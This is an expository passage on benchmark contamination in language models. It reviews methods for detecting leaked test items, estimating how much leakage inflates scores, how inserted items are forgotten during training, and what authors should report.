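Other tests use the probabilities a model gives to text. The simplest assumes that a model gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on, but predictable sentences also get high probabilities from models that were not trained on them. Tseng and colleagues found that models trained on the Pile gave slightly higher probabilities to audiobook sentences in the Pile than to other sentences from the same speech test. But simple n-gram models trained on neither set also gave the sentences in the Pile higher probabilities, so the difference was not clear evidence of memorization.

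Rarer words make a sentence less probable, so a likelihood test for leakage could rate a benchmark of rare words as cleaner than one of common words even if both had leaked equally. Researchers comparing the two should first adjust for how predictable each benchmark would be to a model that had not seen it.

A test based on item order avoids that problem by comparing a benchmark with itself. A model that has never seen a benchmark should not assign a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a shuffled one. For such a model, the chance that the published order is more probable than all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100. The test needs access to the model's probabilities and detects only copies that preserve the order. It would suit a model like ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which wrote out test questions in sequence, but it would miss questions scattered across blogs and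 quiz sites.

Newer methods measure how a model's predictions change when it first reads similar text. In *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues had models predict selected words of a document twice, once with only the preceding text and once with extracts from related documents in front. For a set of positions $W$, the change is

$$\Delta = \sum_{j \in W} \big(\mathbb{I}[\text{correct at } j \text{ with extracts}] - \mathbb{I}[\text{correct at } j \text{ without}]\big)$$

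where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The extracts usually help with new text, because they show the model what kind of document to expect. With memorised text they tend to interfere. In one document from a model's training data, the extracts corrected two predictions and spoiled eleven. In a newer document, they corrected ten and spoiled one.

Lau and colleagues compared several methods on 11 open models whose training data is known. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a method gives a higher contamination score to a dataset the model has seen than to one it hasn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

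| Method | Needs the model's probabilities? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | Yes | 0.585 |
| Likelihood of the least probable tokens (Min-K%) | Yes | 0.599 |
| Likelihood adjusted for how well the text compresses | Yes | 0.759 |
| Change in probabilities after related text (CoDeC) | Yes | 0.961 |
| Change in predicted words after related text | No | 0.952 |

The context-based methods are far better than plain likelihood, but these figures are for whole datasets. On single documents, the method that needs no probabilities had an AUC of about 0.74, which is too low to determine whether a model has seen a particular question. The unseen datasets were also newer than the seen ones, so differences in style or subject may have made the two groups easier to separate.

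The method did not work reliably on five commercial or larger open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that had probably been online for years got scores close to those of material from 2026. MMLU, which is widely copied, scored no higher than the new material on any of the five models. Strong models predict familiar kinds of text so well that related extracts change few of their answers, which leaves the method little to measure. A low contamination score for such a model is therefore poor evidence that a test is uncontaminated.

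Lau and colleagues suggest focusing on difficult or low-frequency text, where a model that hasn't seen the text is less likely to predict the next word correctly. If that works, a test built from rarer words might be easier to audit after it leaks.

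## What an overlap figure says about a score

If 20% of a test's questions match text in a model's training corpus, the model's score could be several points too high or not inflated at all. A matched question raises the score only if the matching text gives the answer, the model learned that answer and kept it until the end of training, and the model would otherwise have got the question wrong.

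Overlap with pretraining data does not always raise a score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found a school science question in FineWeb-Edu with its four options but no answer. A model can also memorise an item without using it. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, cites Magar and Schwartz's distinction between storing a test item and exploiting it, where exploiting means that the stored text changes the model's answer. And if a model already knows that *garrulous* means "talkative", seeing the answer key adds nothing to its score.

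An overlap rate sets an upper limit on how much leaked questions could have inflated a score. If 20% of the questions leaked and the leak helped only with those questions, it added at most 20 points. On a four-option test the limit is about 15 points, because guessing would get a quarter of the leaked questions right. The rate alone is not enough to determine where between zero and 15 points the inflation lies.

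### Comparing matched and unmatched items

The usual way to estimate inflation is to subtract the score on unmatched items from the score on all items. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the result the estimated performance gain (EPG):

$$\mathrm{EPG} = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{unmatched}} = f\,(A_{\text{matched}} - A_{\text{unmatched}})$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $f$ is the share of items that matched.

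Suppose a vocabulary test has 1,000 questions, of which 200 match a corpus. A model answers 180 of the matched questions correctly (90%) and 600 of the other 800 (75%). Its overall score is 78%, so the EPG is 78 − 75 = 3 points.

This equals the inflation only if the matched questions are as hard as the others. Let $A^{*}_{\text{matched}}$ be the accuracy the model would have had on the matched questions without exposure to them. The EPG then has two parts:

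$$\mathrm{EPG} = f\,(A_{\text{matched}} - A^{*}_{\text{matched}}) + f\,(A^{*}_{\text{matched}} - A_{\text{unmatched}})$$

A 3-point estimate combines inflation with a difference in difficulty, so it is compatible with very different amounts of inflation.

| Accuracy on matched questions without exposure | Estimate | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (harder than the rest) | 3 points | 6 points |
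| 75% (equally hard) | 3 points | 3 points |
| 85% (easier) | 3 points | 1 point |
| 90% (easier still) | 3 points | 0 points |

Matched questions could well be easier in a test of words, because questions with more common words are more likely to share short strings with a corpus, and such words can raise a score without any leak. The GPT-3 developers met a similar problem with PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks. Their check flagged 29% of the items, and the model scored 3 points lower on the rest. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall, so the developers suspected that the items people had copied from web pages were easier.

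An author can use the same comparison to adjust the estimate. Suppose an older model that cannot have seen the vocabulary test scores 80% on the matched questions and 70% on the others. If difficulty also accounts for 10 points of the newer model's 15-point gap, leakage explains only the other 5. The estimated inflation is then 20% of 5 points, or 1 point.

Developers have a more exact option. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately insert some test items a known number of times. They can then learn how a memorised item looks to that particular model. For each item $i$, they estimate the probability $m_i$ that it was contaminated and the probability $c_i$ that the model would have answered correctly without contamination. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected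 score is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m_i c_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\big]$$

A correct answer with $m_i = 0.9$ and $c_i = 0.4$ therefore counts as 0.46 of a point. In simulations, dropping contaminated items recovered the true score when the contamination was random. When the contaminated items were hard ones, dropping them left an easier test and inflated the model's score. The least reliable part is $m_i$, because the methods tested could barely recognise items that had appeared only once in training, though they were nearly perfect for items that had appeared 64 or 256 times.

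### Judging overlap measures by score gains

Singh and colleagues used the EPG to judge overlap measures, reasoning that a good measure should flag the items on which exposure helped the model. With their method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), they compared four measures on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models. All seven models date from 2023, and the researchers could search the models' pretraining data.

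Each measure gives an item an overlap score from 0 to 1, such as the share of its tokens in strings that also occur in the corpus. Items above a threshold count as matched. For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest value of

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{EPG}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the item scores and $N$ is the number of unmatched items. In the vocabulary example, $\sigma$ is about 0.41 and $N$ is 800, so $z$ is about 2, just enough to count as significant by the usual standard. With 100 questions in the same proportions, $z$ would be only 0.65.

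The most sensitive measure counted only the longest string an item shared with the corpus. With this measure, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 with the other measures. Adding up all the matches can make an ordinary item look leaked, because arithmetic problems contain stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the".

The researchers tried minimum match lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20 subword tokens, and nearly always found that lengths above 8 left out items on which the models had done unusually well. On PIQA, 67.9% of items had some overlap at a length of 8 but only 33.8% at a length of 10, and including the extra items raised the EPG. Ignoring strings that occurred only once in the corpus had a similar effect to requiring longer matches. Because subword tokens are often shorter than words, the best minimum of 8 tokens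 was much shorter than the 13-word strings in the GPT-3 check.

For the largest Llama model, the EPG was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For the larger Pythia models, the gains were roughly 2 to 8 points. But a high overlap rate did not always come with a gain. The measures flagged up to about half of COPA and of SIQA, a test about social situations, but no model showed a significant gain on either. With lenient settings, the measures could flag up to about 90% of some mathematics and programming tests as overlapping with Pythia's corpus, yet the Pythia models showed no significant gain on those tests.

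Larger models benefited more from contamination in about half of the combinations. For example, the larger Llama models gained more from the same share of flagged items on HumanEval and MMLU, but less on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA. The smaller gains were probably because these models already did well on the unmatched items.

These estimates are correlations, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that searching through unsuitable measures could end up selecting easy items. Short strings often match common phrasing, and Ruzzetti and colleagues found that models do better on common phrasing anyway. A shorter string length could therefore produce a higher EPG even if no question had leaked. Singh and colleagues also question whether all the extra PIQA and HellaSwag matches should count, because scoring on those tests depends on the probability the model assigns to each option's wording.

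### How the effect of repeated questions fades

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal difficulty if they insert the benchmark questions into the training data themselves. Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random positions in the data. They inserted some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and held out 10,000 more. They gave every group the same mix of benchmarks and removed near-duplicates so that training on one question would not help a model answer another.

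The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by Chinchilla, a 2022 study of efficient training.

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

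Four copies added 6 to 16 points, but further training on new text reduced the effect. In the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of data but had no detectable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. When the researchers inserted all the copies early in training, the effect of even 144 copies disappeared after training on another five times the Chinchilla amount.

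They also inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

One cause is weight decay, a standard setting that slightly shrinks a model's weights at every training step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the decay setting, the share of an early update that directly remains after $T$ steps is

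$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{T}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

The 124-million-parameter model forgot faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They did not test these estimates on the finished models.

A model may forget leaked questions in a real corpus less than it did in the experiments. Forgetting was incomplete when the model trained repeatedly on the same text instead of new text, and copies spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than copies bunched at the beginning or end. If a question appears on many websites, its copies would probably be spread throughout training. Adding more crawls to a corpus can also add more copies. The experiments covered only exact copies in pretraining data, so the results do not apply to test items in the data developers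 use after pretraining.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same general pattern in models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on up to 500 billion tokens. They inserted test items and other texts into the training data, randomly assigning each up to 256 copies. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, and models could forget texts that stopped appearing. The leading models of 2026 are far larger, and larger models memorise more readily, so the number of copies that matters may be different for them.

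### When the model has to write out a solution

Many newer benchmarks require a written solution instead of a multiple-choice answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on corpora containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with solutions.

Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies of the test in the training data and came close to the maximum with about 100. One hundred copies is a very large amount. The test contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies would make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest model's.

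A single copy made the solutions noticeably more probable under nearly all the models but did not help them solve the problems. Likelihood can therefore reveal exposure that had no effect on the score. Recalling a whole solution is difficult because one wrong token can make the later ones wrong too. If a model had a 99% chance of recalling each token, it would reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. At high levels of contamination, sampling more randomly from the model's predictions cut scores by a factor of up to 40.

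The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Their models were too small to solve such problems, so they could only recite. Larger models can gain from reworded items, as the experiments with semantic duplicates showed. The results are also a poor guide to vocabulary tests, where the answer is often one word, which is much easier to recall than a page of algebra.

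### An experiment with private answers

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure using questions that a model could not answer by ability. Each of the 2,048 task families involves a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model sees a code and four possible values, and a private list determines which value belongs to that code. A model that has not seen the list can only guess.

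Singh trained pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. One adapter in each pair learned the private associations for half of the families, and the other learned those for the other half. Every family therefore had an exposed and an unexposed result from the same base model, so differences in difficulty between families cancel out.

| Model and task | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain |
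|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 points |

The gains were 3.21 to 10.31 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.80 to 5.60 points when the table names or data fields also changed. The code and the correct value stayed the same, so the models had learned an association that did not depend on the exact wording.

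The gains are modest given that every exposed family was in the training data. If a model guessed whenever it didn't recall the value, it recalled the value for about 4% to 14% of exposed families. The size of the gains also depends on Singh's settings, which included running the adapters at well below full strength.

These figures do not show how much a web leak would add to a score. Each training record appeared 32 times in a short fine-tuning run, one of the two record formats matched the test, and training focused on the answer. A question in a pretraining corpus may appear once, in a different format, with trillions of tokens after it, which should make it easier to forget. But a real answer may be easier to learn than an arbitrary code, because other text supports it. Singh describes the result as the effect of one controlled kind of exposure, not of contamination on the web.

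### Turning an overlap rate into points

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a March 2026 audit, shows what can go wrong without such a measurement. The audit searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged a question if extracts from the top five results contained more than 30% of its 8-grams along with the correct answer. It flagged 13.8% of the questions as contaminated.

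They then estimated the gain by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4:

$$0.74 \times 0.138 \times 0.4 \approx 0.04$$

The audit presents this as the EPG from ConTAM, but ConTAM's EPG is the difference between two measured scores and has no such factor. The 4-point figure therefore doesn't show that any model did better on the flagged questions.

The factor also implies implausible scores. For the overall EPG to be 4 points, the models would need to get about 99% of the flagged questions right and 70% of the others. For the professional subjects, the audit gives an accuracy of 78%, a contamination rate of 12.7% and an EPG of 4 points. Those figures would require about 105% accuracy on the flagged questions, and even perfect answers would give an EPG of only 3.2 points.

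The 13.8% is still evidence that many questions are online with their answers, but it does not show that the six models tested were trained on those questions. Most of these models' training corpora are not public.

The same audit had the models answer 100 other MMLU questions in their original form and in two reworded forms. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described key subjects indirectly. The new wording may have made the questions harder, which could explain some of the drop.

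### What an author can report

Rewording questions is more informative when the author also tests a model that has not seen the originals. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, even the models they treated as clean scored about 21 points higher on the originals, because the paraphrases were harder. After they subtracted the clean models' difference, the remaining difference was 18.7 points in models deliberately trained on test sets and about −1 point in models trained only on the benchmarks' training questions.

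They then ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original items and again on the paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A leak that helps every model equally does not change their order, so a ranking can be sound even if all the scores are too high. The study is weaker evidence about how much the scores were inflated, because its clean baseline was Llama 2, which may have been trained on some of the benchmarks. The models are also mostly from 2023 and 2024, and a model could still rise in a ranking if it has memorised far more of the test than the others.

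An author who has searched a corpus should report the number of matches, how many included the answer, and the scores on matched and unmatched items. Singh and colleagues also recommend reporting the threshold. Scores from an unexposed model or from people help show whether the matched items are easier. Without such a comparison, the author should describe the estimated performance gain (EPG) as a difference in scores, not as inflation.

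For the vocabulary test above, the author could report that 200 of 1,000 questions matched, that the model scored 90% on those and 75% on the rest, and that an older model had a 10-point gap. The adjusted estimate is 1 point of inflation, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points if the two models' errors are independent, so the data would be compatible with no inflation. If the author has only an overlap rate, it is more responsible to report the rate and leave the score as it is.
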